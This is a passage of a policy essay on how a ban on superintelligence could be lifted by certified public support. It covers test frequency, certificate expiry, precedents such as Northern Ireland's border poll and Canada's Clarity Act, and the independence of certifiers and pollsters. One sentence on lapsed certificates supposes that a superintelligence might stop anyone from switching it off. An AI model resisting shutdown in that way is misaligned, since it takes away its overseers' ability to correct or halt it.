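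A strict rule still seems right for the decision to lift the ban, because the public can correct a false refusal at the next test but may never be able to correct a false certification. People who expect superintelligence to save many lives will consider the delay more harmful and might prefer a margin of 1 or 2 points.

### How often to test

Frequent tests shorten the wait for a result, but they cost more and create more chances of passing by luck. The table shows what happens over ten years if true support stays at exactly 60 per cent, the polls are unbiased and each test involves 2,500 interviews. The number of interviews is a rough guide to the cost.

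| Interval | Tests in ten years | Interviews | Chance of a false certification at a pass mark of 62% | Pass mark that keeps the total risk at 5% | Growth in AI time horizons between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 120 | 300,000 | Over 99% | 64.0% | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 20 | 50,000 | 64% | 63.4% | 3 times |
| Two years | 5 | 12,500 | 23% | 62.8% | 100 times |
| Five years | 2 | 5,000 | 10% | 62.4% | Too far ahead to project |

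The last column uses figures from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system is expected to complete on 50% of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks.

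The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a hundredfold increase would not make AI a hundred times better at everything. The growth rate looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons were much less certain. A 10 per cent change in the doubling time, in either direction, would put two years' growth between 67 and 170 times.

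At that pace, people who answered a survey two years ago were thinking about very different AI. Something that sounded like science fiction in one round could be in everyday use by the next. An effective ban would presumably slow progress at the frontier, which would make less frequent surveys less of a problem. But legal AI might keep improving, and it would continue to shape what people thought about banned AI.

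Intervals of several years work best for questions on which opinion changes slowly. Northern Ireland's law on a united Ireland, for example, requires at least seven years between referendums. A long gap stops the losing side from repeating the vote until it wins. But if the public came to support superintelligence just after a failed test, it would have to wait years for another.

Monthly tests would detect a change quickly, but the difference between two polls of 2,500 people each has a standard error of 1.7 points, so most month-to-month movements would be noise. A brief surge of enthusiasm after a medical breakthrough could also meet the threshold and lead to a permanent decision.

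The best arrangement is probably a monthly tracking poll with no official effect and a formal test every six months. The tracker would show change well, because a constant bias cancels when one poll is subtracted from another, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out. The formal tests could be larger and use more than one firm and mode. A good reason to require two passes in a row is that support would then have to last at least six months, although this would not correct any bias the tests share.

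The formal tests could wait until scientists have agreed on safety, because no level of public support could lift the ban before then. Waiting would save money and keep the number of tests small. The tracker could start immediately and record how opinion changes.

Test dates should be fixed in advance. If developers could choose when to test, they would do so when support peaked in the tracker. A new sample would protect against the tracker's chance errors, but not against a real surge in support that was about to fade.

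### When a certificate should expire

A certificate describes opinion at one moment, and opinion can change quickly. In 2023, Pew recorded a rise in concern about AI of almost two points a month. If support for superintelligence fell at the same speed from 65 per cent, it would be below the threshold in about three months. But the Pew figure then barely moved for three years, so an old certificate might still be accurate, though checking would require another survey.

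If formal tests were held every six months, a certificate could last until the next result and lapse automatically if the next test did not take place. Without the automatic lapse, a government that favoured superintelligence could keep an old certificate valid by cancelling the survey.

Renewal should probably have a lower pass mark than the original certificate. If the certifier used the 65 per cent mark again and true support were 66 per cent, about one renewal in five would fail by chance. Permission to build would lapse and return even though nobody had changed their mind. With a renewal mark of 60 per cent, this would hardly ever happen, but the certifier would lose its margin for bias. Polls that overstated support by 3 points could then keep a certificate in force when true support was only 58 per cent. A renewal mark of 62 or 63 per cent might be a fair compromise.

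A certificate's expiry can protect the public only if it comes before the system is finished, and development could be fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. This is roughly when an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Until recently Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, gave it a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. If they are right, a company with a new two-year certificate could fully automate AI research, and perhaps build superintelligence, before anyone asked the public again.

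The effect of a lapsed certificate depends on how far the work has gone. Before development starts, the ban would return. During development, a regulator could order the company to stop and to delete or lock away the unfinished system. This would waste a lot of money, but the public could still choose whether to allow superintelligence. Once a superintelligence exists, withdrawing support would probably achieve much less. The company might have made copies, hospitals and armies might depend on it, and other developers would know that it could be built. If the scientists had been wrong about control, the system might also be able to prevent anyone from switching it off.

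The survey just before completion is therefore more valuable than any survey after it. A law could require a company to have a certificate no more than three months old before it started the final stage of training, and another before it put the system to use. But developers may not know in advance which stage will produce superintelligence, so the law would have to tie the requirement to something measurable, such as the amount of computing power or the results of capability tests.

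Short certificates also have drawbacks. A company that expected to lose public support would have a reason to finish before the next survey, and might test its system less thoroughly to save time. The law could weaken that incentive by denying companies any right to keep or use a system completed after support had lapsed. Some investors would also refuse to put billions of dollars into a project that a survey could end six months later, but that may be acceptable for a technology that is supposed to depend on continuing public consent.

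## Where does measured public support already bear on official decisions?

Some official decisions already depend on the level of public support. A British minister must call a referendum on Irish unification if a majority for it looks likely, and politicians on both sides of Scotland's independence debate have proposed a polling threshold for a second referendum. The organisations that plan to bury nuclear waste in Britain and Canada need a community willing to host it. US presidential candidates used to need 15 per cent in the polls to join the main televised debates. Canada's House of Commons has to judge whether a province has voted clearly for secession.

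People have argued over these arrangements for years, so their weaknesses are well known. They differ in what they measure, who judges the result, how much support is enough and how often anyone checks. In nearly all of them, evidence of public support leads to a further decision rather than settling the matter.

### Northern Ireland's undefined test

The *Northern Ireland Act 1998* requires the UK government's Secretary of State for Northern Ireland to judge public opinion. The minister may call a referendum on a united Ireland at any time, and must call one if it "appears likely" that a majority of those voting would choose unification. Referendums must be at least seven years apart. The Act does not specify what evidence the minister should use or how often to review it.

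The wording comes from the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, was in the government that signed it. In the Irish Examiner's *Taoiseach says criteria for Northern Ireland border poll need to be discussed* (2026), he calls the criteria "perhaps deliberately vague". Max Tegmark has defended the Statement on Superintelligence in much the same way. The vagueness may have made the Agreement easier to sign, but 28 years later the public still does not know what would trigger a referendum.

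Raymond McCord, a victims' campaigner, went to court in 2017 to make the minister publish a policy on calling the referendum. He argued that such an important decision should be transparent and consistent, and that the minister could not predict how a majority would vote without first deciding who could vote. The second argument seems strong, because the minister names the electorate in the same order that calls the referendum.

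McCord lost in the High Court in 2018, and the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland rejected all his arguments in *Raymond McCord's Application* (2020). The judges thought a strict policy would stop the minister from responding to unpredictable events such as Brexit, while a policy flexible enough to allow for them would be "worthless". They also thought the minister could reasonably worry that consulting on a policy would disrupt power-sharing between unionists and nationalists. They described the decision as "essentially a political judgment" that opinion polls alone could not determine.

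The judges did require the minister to be honest and rigorously impartial, and ruled out calling a referendum solely to defeat unification and block another vote for seven years. If a majority for unification seems likely, the minister must call a referendum even if it would be against the public interest. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the order.

The court's choice between a rigid policy and a worthless one leaves out a middle course, which a group of 12 academics based at University College London described a year later. The Constitution Unit's *Final Report* (2021) lists six kinds of evidence that the minister might use:

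- votes cast in elections;
- surveys and opinion polls;
- qualitative evidence;
- a vote in the Northern Ireland Assembly;
- seats won at elections; and
- demographic data.

The group did not think anyone could fix the weight of each in advance, but it gave some guidance. Demographic data should only be background, and qualitative evidence should not override strong numbers. A slender majority would be enough, but only after a consistent body of evidence had built up. An independent panel of experts could help the minister assess it. In its interim findings, summarised in Trinity College Dublin's *Interim report released*, the group also asked the minister to consider how reliable different kinds of polling are. Under this guidance, the minister would still have to judge exactly when to act, but would find it harder to ignore a long run of good polls or to act on a single bad one.

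### What the polls on Irish unity would tell a minister

The polls available to the minister disagree. Melaugh's *Unification* lists results since 2013. Two polls published six days apart in February 2020 found 29 and 45 per cent support for a united Ireland. Part of the gap came from respondents who answered "don't know", but excluding them still gives 36 and 49 per cent. Three online polls between 2017 and 2019 put unity ahead, one of them by 13 points, but no minister called a referendum.

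The Loop's *Is Brexit bringing us closer to a United Ireland?* reports that measured support for Irish unity since the Brexit vote has ranged from 21 per cent in a face-to-face survey to 52 per cent online. Advocates of face-to-face interviews say online polls attract people already committed to one side. However, the Royal Irish Academy's *Explaining the different results in opinion polls on Irish unity* notes that people in a divided society may not want to tell a stranger what they think. Polls during the conflict underestimated support for Sinn Féin, now the largest nationalist party. Face-to-face interviews are the best protection against AI agents, but they may not get the most honest answers on subjects people find dangerous or embarrassing to discuss.

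Question wording adds to the confusion. One pollster asked about a united Ireland "in the EU", a phrase that should have been unnecessary because Ireland is already a member. FactCheckNI's *Politics in NI when is a poll on a united Ireland* reports a suggestion that this wording attracted people who wanted to rejoin the EU.

A single survey can support different conclusions about Irish unity, depending on which question is cited. *Bordering on a Poll?* (Hayward and Rosher, 2025) analyses the 2024 Northern Ireland Life and Times survey of 1,199 adults. If a referendum were held tomorrow, 36 per cent said they would vote for Irish unity and 42 per cent for staying in the United Kingdom. When respondents were asked about the best long-term policy, the shares were 32 and 45 per cent. Thirty per cent called themselves nationalist, and the same share called themselves unionist.

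The law concerns people who would vote, but the survey also includes the roughly 40 per cent of the electorate who usually do not. Hayward and Rosher point out that if three people in 100 switched from no to yes, the two sides would be level. The minister could then reasonably decide either way on the available evidence.

The Institute for Government's *Irish reunification* reports that unification had become the most popular long-term option in the survey by 2025, with 33 per cent against 32 per cent for the current system of devolved government. But the survey splits support for the United Kingdom between devolution and direct rule from London, and another 11 per cent preferred direct rule in 2024. Campaigners can therefore accurately say that unity is the leading option even though more people want to stay in the United Kingdom. In June 2026, the University of Liverpool's *Northern Ireland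 public opinion survey shows majority wish to remain in UK* reported a majority for staying, based on 1,534 electors.

### How ministers have handled the question

Governments have had many chances to define the test for calling a border poll but have avoided doing so. In a letter covered in The Irish Times' *British government declines to set out criteria for a Border poll*, the Northern Ireland Office accepted that the minister's judgement must rest on objective and reliable evidence. But it cited the McCord litigation to explain why the government did not have to reveal what that evidence would be.

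In opposition, the Labour Party promised to publish criteria for calling a border poll. Hilary Benn dropped the promise after taking over the brief in 2023, saying he was "not persuaded" a formula was possible (The Irish News, *Hilary Benn rows back on predecessor's pledge to spell out border poll*, 2023). After Labour won power, a junior minister, Fleur Anderson, said in April 2025 that the decision would be based on opinion polls (Murray, *Fleur Anderson MP*). Her department quickly replied that the decision belonged solely to the Secretary of State. eolas Magazine quotes Benn, by then Secretary of State, as saying there was "only one criterion" and that the Agreement clearly set it out. A day later, Benn answered a parliamentary question about his criteria by citing the court ruling (*Sovereignty*, 2025).

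Savage and Black's *Irish border poll ‘off the table’, says Andy Burnham* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in August 2026 that a referendum was "off the table". Nationalists accused him of defying the Agreement, and his Northern Ireland Secretary said he had meant only that day's talks. The Anglo-Celt's *Burnham's border poll comments* points out that no prime minister can remove the possibility of a referendum. But a government that does not want one can keep saying that a majority is unlikely, and critics have no published test to prove it wrong.

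Nationalists boycotted the only referendum on Irish unity so far, held in 1973. Turnout was 58 per cent, and 99 per cent of those who voted chose the United Kingdom. Opponents of superintelligence could also boycott a survey, which would inflate the measured support.

### Scotland's two versions of 60 per cent

Scotland voted against independence by 55 to 45 per cent in 2014. The following year, newspapers reported that senior figures in the Scottish National Party (SNP) wanted polls to show support at about 60 per cent for a year before they risked another referendum. This threshold never became law, but the party had good reason to set it high, because a second defeat could have ended the campaign for a generation.

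The UK government later used the same figure, when Alister Jack, its Secretary of State for Scotland, said in August 2021 that he would acknowledge a desire for a referendum if 60 per cent of people consistently wanted one over a reasonably long period. The SNP's figure concerned support for independence itself. Polls could meet one test and not the other, because someone who opposes independence might still want a vote to settle the argument, and someone who favours it might prefer to wait until a win looks certain.

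Neither side specified which polls would count, how far support could dip before the year had to start again, or how to treat undecided respondents. If a tenth of the public were undecided, 60 per cent of those with a view would be only 54 per cent of everyone.

Jack also set his threshold after a long run of polls in 2020 had put independence ahead, with support reaching 58 per cent in one of them. He may have thought 60 per cent was a fair test of settled opinion, but nationalists could easily conclude that he had picked a number just out of reach. The threshold would have been easier to defend if both sides had agreed on it in 2014.

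The SNP's 2016 manifesto said the Scottish Parliament should be able to hold another referendum if there was clear and sustained evidence of majority support for independence, or if circumstances changed significantly, such as Scotland having to leave the European Union against its will. The second condition allowed the party to ask for a referendum in 2017, after the Brexit vote, even though most polls still showed a majority against independence. A law on superintelligence could have the same weakness if it let a government bypass the public-support threshold in an emergency, such as a rival country's apparent lead in AI.

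In September 2022, newspapers reported that Liz Truss's team wanted a law allowing another Scottish independence referendum only if support for holding one had been at least 60 per cent for at least a year. Independence would then have required yes votes from more than half of the entire electorate. At the 2014 turnout of 84.6 per cent, that would have meant about 59 per cent of the votes. Truss left office within weeks, and the plan went no further. In November 2022, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not hold a referendum without Westminster's consent. The UK government therefore still decides whether to allow one, and no law obliges it to agree at any level of public support.

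### Communities asked to take nuclear waste

Britain comes closest to letting an opinion poll serve as formal consent. The government wants to bury its most radioactive waste deep underground. Under its 2018 policy for England, a community can work with the developer for years while geologists study the site. The community must then pass a "test of public support" before the developer seeks permission to build.

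The policy allows several methods for the test, including a local referendum, a formal consultation and statistically representative polling. A partnership that includes residents and councils works out the details, and the main local councils have to agree before the test goes ahead. The test measures support among people living in the area around the proposed facility. National policy does not set a percentage, so each community would have to decide what level of support was enough.

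The test takes place only once, and until then the community can withdraw. If residents say no, the project ends there, but if they say yes, the developer still needs planning consent and approval from the nuclear and environmental regulators.

An earlier attempt failed despite a favourable poll. In 2012 Ipsos MORI asked people in Cumbria, in north-west England, whether their area should take part in the search for a site. Support was 68 per cent in Copeland, the district with the Sellafield nuclear site, 51 per cent in neighbouring Allerdale and 50 per cent in the rest of the county. Both district councils voted in January 2013 to continue, but the county council also had to agree, and its cabinet voted seven to three against.

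Some residents may have felt cheated by that decision, though the county had never promised to follow the poll. The councillors had to consider the geology, tourism and how far they trusted the government, none of which the poll covered in any depth. The present policy still gives councils a great deal of power. Lincolnshire County Council withdrew in June 2025, so people around the proposed site at Theddlethorpe never got to take part in the test of public support.

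Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear power companies set up, wanted a "compelling" demonstration that a community was willing to host nuclear waste, and it let each community decide how to provide one. Two Ontario municipalities provided theirs in 2024.

| | Ignace | South Bruce |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Advisory vote online and in person, plus a consultant's interviews and discussions with residents | Referendum online and by phone |
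| Date | April 2024 | October 2024 |
| Result | 77% yes, from 640 votes | 51.2% yes, with 1,604 votes for and 1,526 against |
| Who made the decision | Council, which voted in favour in July | Voters, because turnout was above 50% |

South Bruce, where the majority was 78 votes, shows the limits of surveys. A random sample of 1,000 of its roughly 4,500 voters would have had a margin of error of about 2.8 points, too wide to show which side was ahead. Counting everyone's vote settled the result, partly because the municipality had fixed the rule beforehand. But 51.2 per cent is hardly "compelling", the organisation's word, in the ordinary sense, and opponents could reasonably say that the town's rule did not match it.

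In November 2024 the organisation chose the site near Ignace, after the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had also agreed to continue. South Bruce had agreed too but was not chosen, so willingness only made a community eligible. Regulators still had years of work to do before construction could start.

The Canadian process has been less successful at deciding whose consent matters. The chosen site is outside Ignace's boundaries, about 40 kilometres away. Eagle Lake First Nation, which the organisation did not treat as a host, challenged the decision in court. Ignace also stood to receive about 170 million Canadian dollars over several decades, while people living along the transport routes would bear some of the risk without a vote. With superintelligence, the dispute over whose consent matters would be much larger, since a mistake could affect people in every country.

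### The 15 per cent rule for presidential debates

The clearest numerical rule comes from the United States. The Commission on Presidential Debates, a private non-profit, ran the main televised debates from 1988 to 2020. From 2000 it invited only candidates who averaged at least 15 per cent across five national polls and were on the ballot in enough states to win. It chose the pollsters with advice from Frank Newport of Gallup and checked the average shortly before each debate.

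In August 2016, the Commission on Presidential Debates named the five polls it would average weeks later to decide which candidates to invite. Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate, averaged 8.4 per cent and was not invited. Anyone could do the same calculation, so the commission had little room to favour a candidate. But the five pollsters chose their own wording and samples, so the average combined answers to slightly different questions.

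The rule did not allow for sampling error. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the average would be about 0.5 points, so a candidate with 14.5 per cent support would have had roughly a one in six chance of qualifying by luck. That risk is tolerable for a debate, because one wrong invitation does limited harm.

Critics complained more that the 15 per cent rule was circular, because candidates who are kept out of the debates find it hard to become well known enough to qualify. The rule would have excluded Ross Perot, who was polling below 10 per cent shortly before the 1992 debates. The commission used looser criteria that year and invited him, and he won 19 per cent of the vote.

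In 2014 Level the Playing Field, a group that wanted to open the debates to independents, complained to the Federal Election Commission, whose rules require debate organisers to use "pre-established objective criteria". The group argued that polls were too inaccurate to decide who should debate in races with more than two serious candidates, and that an independent would have to spend more than $250 million to become well enough known to reach 15 per cent in the polls.

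The regulator dismissed the complaint. In February 2017 a federal judge ruled that it had not properly considered the evidence and told it to look again. The regulator reached the same conclusion but gave fuller reasons. The judge accepted them in 2019, and an appeals court upheld that decision in June 2020. These rulings suggest that a published polling rule can survive a determined legal challenge if the body defending it explains its reasons. They do not show that 15 per cent was the right number, because the courts only had to decide whether the regulator had acted reasonably.

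The commission's rule stopped determining who could debate in 2024, when Joe Biden and Donald Trump agreed to debate on television networks without the commission. CNN wrote its own rule, which required 15 per cent in four separate polls. The commission had no legal power to stop them. A certifier for superintelligence would be equally easy to bypass unless the ban gave the certifier's decision legal effect.

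### Canada's test of a clear majority

Quebec voted against sovereignty by 50.6 to 49.4 per cent in 1995. The question mentioned an offer of partnership with Canada and an agreement that Quebec politicians had signed that June, and critics argued that many people did not understand what a yes would mean. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate, but it left politicians to decide what "clear" meant.

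Under Canada's Clarity Act of 2000, the House of Commons normally has 30 days after a province publishes a secession referendum question to judge whether the question is clear. A question fails if it asks only for a mandate to negotiate, or if it mixes secession with other options, such as a partnership. If the House finds the question unclear, the federal government may not negotiate secession on the basis of the result.

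After the vote, the House judges whether the majority was clear, considering its size, the turnout and anything else it thinks relevant. The Act sets no figure. Quebec responded with its own law, under which 50 per cent plus one vote is enough. If 52 per cent had voted to leave, the two governments would have had incompatible rules for interpreting the result.

No province voted on secession in the Act's first 25 years, so the House's discretion went untested in that time. The Act's supporters can argue that no single percentage suits every case, since 55 per cent on a turnout of 90 per cent is more convincing than 60 per cent on a turnout of 40 per cent, but a formula set in advance could account for turnout. House members would also be judging a result they had probably campaigned against.

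### Which features suit superintelligence

The table compares the cases on the same points.

| Case | What people measure | Who judges | Threshold | How often | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | Likely majority among people who would vote | Secretary of State | More than half, if it "appears likely" | No schedule for reviews; at least seven years between referendums | The evidence that counts is undefined |
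| Scotland (proposals) | Support for independence, or for a referendum on it | UK government | About 60%, sustained | Repeated polls, for a year in some versions | The sides measure different things |
| UK nuclear waste | Support near the site | Local partnership and councils | No national figure | Once, before applying to build | Councils can withdraw before residents have their say |
| Canadian nuclear waste | Willingness of a host community | Community, then the waste organisation | "Compelling", with local rules | Once | Neighbours dispute who counts as a host |
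| US debates (2000 to 2020) | Average support in five national polls | Debate commission | 15% | Before each debate | Little-known candidates struggle to qualify |
| Clarity Act | Referendum result | House of Commons | A "clear" majority | After each vote on secession | The House decides what is clear after seeing the result |

The debate commission's rule is the best model for the calculation. The commission set a polling threshold, named the polls in advance and took outside advice on which to use. A certifier would also need to have every pollster ask the same question and to allow a margin for error.

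Canada's approach of judging the question separately from the result would also work well here. A legislature could have 30 days to object to the wording before any fieldwork, and lose the right to object once interviews began. The same legislature should not decide afterwards what counts as strong support. Scotland's insistence on sustained support is useful too, if the law defines "sustained" as passing two scheduled tests in a row.

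Northern Ireland's law adds a duty to act, which makes public support harder for a minister to ignore than it is for the UK government in Scotland. But McCord's defeat shows that a duty gives the public little to enforce if the evidence of support remains a matter of political judgement. That evidence should be defined while support is low and neither side can be sure whom the definition will help. *Working Group on Unification Referendums on the Island of Ireland* (Renwick, 2021) makes the same case for planning a referendum before one is close.

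A community near a nuclear waste site can negotiate its own terms while other communities remain free to refuse, but no town or country could take on superintelligence by itself without affecting everyone else. The right to withdraw until late in the process also applies to superintelligence, because a ban could return if support collapsed before anyone had finished building it.

These cases differ most in what happens after the survey. If a minister in Northern Ireland misreads the polls, Parliament can refuse the order, voters can reject unification, and voters in the Republic would also have to agree. Regulators can still refuse after a British community says yes. These later steps make it reasonable to act when a majority only seems likely. Only the debate commission let polls settle the matter, and it could correct a mistake before the next debate.

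A survey on superintelligence might have no such step after it. If the certifier waited for scientific consensus before testing public support, which seems sensible, the survey would be the last condition for lifting the ban. Scientists would already have given their answer, and a poll that overstated support by 3 points would give them no reason to revisit it. A law that followed the existing pattern would require another decision after the survey, such as a vote in the legislature or a licence for each project.

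## Who should certify the result?

Even if a legislature votes after the survey, someone has to tell it officially whether support has reached the threshold. If the certifier only compares a published result with a published threshold, almost any honest body could do the job. The choice of certifier matters far more if that body also writes the question or hires the pollster.

### Five separate jobs

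A certification involves five jobs: writing the question, interviewing people, turning their answers into an estimate, auditing that work, and declaring the result. In ordinary polling, one or two organisations do everything. The Future of Life Institute proposed the public-support condition, paid for the poll, and then announced in Hardin's release that superintelligence did not meet it. A polling firm did the interviews and analysis, and no independent auditor appears to have checked them.

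Some combinations of roles are worse than others. A body that both writes the question and declares the result can pick wording that leads to the declaration it wants. An analyst who also audits has to report their own mistakes, and a certifier who also audits would have to admit any error in their declaration. Having one firm do both the interviews and the analysis is less dangerous, provided it settles its exclusions and weights before seeing the answers to the main question.

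Splitting the work among five bodies would also be slower than giving it to one, and each body could hold up the others or blame them for a bad result. The law would therefore need to set a deadline for each body and name a substitute to take over if that body missed its deadline.

British official statistics already have a separate auditor. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we do* describes the regulator as independent of ministers and separate from the organisations that produce the figures, including the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The separation is incomplete, because the regulator and the ONS both belong to the UK Statistics Authority, but the regulator has still embarrassed the ONS.

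The clearest example is the Labour Force Survey, which the ONS uses to estimate unemployment. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026*, the response rate had fallen to 12.7 per cent by the third quarter of 2023, and the regulator withdrew the survey's accreditation that November. The rate recovered to 21.3 per cent by early 2025. Even so, Liz McKeown, a director at the ONS, wrote in August 2026 that the ONS would not seek reaccreditation for most of the figures and would concentrate on a replacement survey. The regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, has changed the status of those figures from suspended to cancelled, but stressed that he was not criticising the organisations' trustworthiness.

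In another case, the Office for Statistics Regulation cancelled the accreditation of figures on gender identity from the 2021 census because of uncertainty about how people had responded. The cancellation came in September 2024, more than three years after the census. If an auditor took that long to discover that people had misunderstood a question about superintelligence, it might already have been built.

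### The dismissal of the US labor statistics commissioner

Official statisticians can lose their jobs over an unwelcome number. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000. Legis1 (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. Without giving evidence, he called the figures "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad" (Economic Policy Institute, *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*).

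McEntarfer could hardly have rigged the estimates. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) explains that the commissioner plays no part in producing them and sees them only shortly before release. She was in the second year of a four-year term, and the Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8 (Fortune, 2025).

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, to replace her, and promised that Antoni would make the numbers "HONEST and ACCURATE" (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names EJ Antoni to Lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* (2025)). The White House withdrew the nomination weeks later because Antoni did not have the votes (Bloomberg Government's *White House Pulls Antoni’s Nomination for Head of BLS* (2025)). A career official ran the agency until August 2026, when the Senate approved Brett Matsumoto, an economist from inside the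 bureau, by 51 votes to 47. Senators voted on dozens of nominees together, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what they thought of Matsumoto.

The figures themselves still seem sound. Mutikani (2026) reports no evidence of manipulation, and the bureau kept publishing bad news under the president who had dismissed its head. On the day Matsumoto was confirmed, it made its largest downward revisions to job growth since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

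The agency was in worse condition than its statistics. The administration had disbanded its advisory boards before the dismissal, and more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Heidi Shierholz of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argues in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026) that whistleblowers would expose actual tampering, and that lost trust and withheld resources might do more damage in the long run. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 also stopped the bureau from collecting the data for October's unemployment rate, the first such gap in its history. A shutdown could also make a certification survey miss a round without anyone intending it.

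A survey on superintelligence would be easier to manipulate than employment figures, because it has no equivalent of the payroll records and tax receipts that economists can compare with those figures. An official who feared dismissal could also find a technical reason to void an unwelcome survey, without falsifying anything.

### What statistics laws protect

McEntarfer's four-year term did not protect her because American law lets the president remove the commissioner early. Since 2017, Canadian law has allowed the government to remove the chief statistician only for cause. EU law makes the heads of national statistics offices solely responsible for their methods and for when they publish. In Britain, a body outside ministers' control judges official statistics under the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, which took effect in April 2008 (*Accredited official statistics* (2012)).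 Only that body can withdraw accreditation.

Laws meant to keep official statistics independent do not always protect the statisticians. In 2017 a Greek court convicted Andreas Georgiou, the former head of the country's statistics office, of sending deficit figures to the EU without his board's approval, although the EU's own statisticians had accepted the figures.

Laws of this kind also protect methods better than they protect budgets. A president who could not dismiss a certifier might still withhold its funding, and the General Social Survey depends on grants that can lapse. A law on superintelligence should fund several survey rounds in advance, give members of the certifying body single terms that end in different years, and allow their removal only for proven misconduct. Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change of method and explain it publicly beforehand.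 A certifier would need that rule in law, since the next head might not make the same promise.

### What quality marks check

Most recognised quality marks for pollsters are weaker evidence of quality than their names suggest, so a certifier that hires a pollster with one may still need to do much of the auditing.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) runs a free, voluntary scheme for survey organisations, described in its *Transparency Initiative*. Members disclose their sponsor, exact questions, sampling, weighting and checks for bots, and reviewers look at two of their reports every two years. But AAPOR makes "no judgment about the approach, quality or rigor" of the methods. Members may use AI-generated samples if they disclose them, so a poll with no human respondents could comply.

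Britain's equivalent, the British Polling Council, calls itself "neither an arbiter nor a guarantee of quality" in its *Statement on Reporting of Polls and Surveys*. Its *Making A Complaint* explains that the council cannot rule on question wording or sampling, and that members may not present membership as a mark of quality. The council does require members to disclose all relevant questions, which its *AGM Minutes* describe as a way to stop clients from cherry-picking.

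Members must also name the client, though that may not reveal much. In January 2024 The Daily Telegraph published a large YouGov poll, which led to a controversy over who had commissioned it. The British Polling Council's *YouGov MRP poll for Conservative Britain Alliance* names the client, but a reader who had never heard of the Alliance would still not know who had paid for the poll. The American scheme handles this better because its members must also disclose the original source of funding when it differs from the sponsor.

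ISO 20252, the international standard for market, opinion and social research, requires more than disclosure. Outside auditors check how a company trains staff, manages projects, handles data and maintains panels. More than 400 agencies hold the certificate, and the 2026 edition adds requirements on AI and data quality, according to the Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard* (2026). The association is a trade body whose subsidiary sells these audits, so it has an interest in praising them.

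The certificate has two gaps that matter here. According to Market Research Society's *Quality Standards, ISO and IQCS*, each company lists which parts of the standard its certificate covers, so a firm could be certified for fieldwork but not for sampling. Companies also need to keep primary records for only 12 months, unless they agree on a different period with the client. A dispute about lifting a ban could easily last longer, so the certifier should ask for the records to be archived permanently.

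British accreditation of official statistics comes closest to what a certifier needs, because the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) considers whether figures are strong enough for the decisions that depend on them. *What does it mean to be an accredited official statistic*, written by a member of OSR staff, says that the regulator does not look for a "gold standard" and that less accurate figures may be acceptable where people need them quickly. OSR's *Accredited Official Statistics Policy* adds that a producer must not publish statistics that would materially mislead users. But the scheme covers only official statistics, so a private pollster could follow the regulator's code voluntarily but could not earn accreditation.

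| Mark | What somebody checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AAPOR Transparency Initiative | Whether members disclose their methods, in two reports every two years | Whether the methods are any good |
| British Polling Council membership | Whether members disclose the client, methods and questions, mainly after a complaint | Wording, sampling and how newspapers report the poll |
| ISO 20252 | Whether a company follows set procedures for the services it has listed | Whether a particular result is accurate |
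| UK accredited official statistics | Whether figures are trustworthy, good enough for their use and valuable to users | Any survey that is not an official statistic |

None of these marks would show that a question about superintelligence was fair or that the sample resembled the public. The first three could be required of firms bidding to do the interviews. The certification would still need its own auditor, with access to the raw answers.

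### Whom the public would trust

Bryson Gillette asked Americans in 2025 who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI". International scientific organisations came first, and the Future of Life Institute describes national government agencies as "a very close second". Independent scientific organisations were third and the companies developing the technology fourth. Around half of adults favoured one of the two types of scientific organisation.

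The ranking varied between groups. People who knew least about what current AI can do ranked the companies first, as did people who already supported superhuman AI. The people most likely to welcome a certificate would therefore prefer a certifier that most others would reject. One adult in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey that found less agreement. RAND, an American research institute, asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most popular single answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the listed arrangements, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership rather than private firms, the US government or another government. The paper treats "none of the above" as having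 no opinion, but the survey had no separate "don't know" option, so some of these people may have firmly believed that nobody on the list deserved their trust.

Neither survey included a question about who should announce a poll result. Someone might want scientists to decide how to develop AI and still prefer a familiar election official to do the counting.

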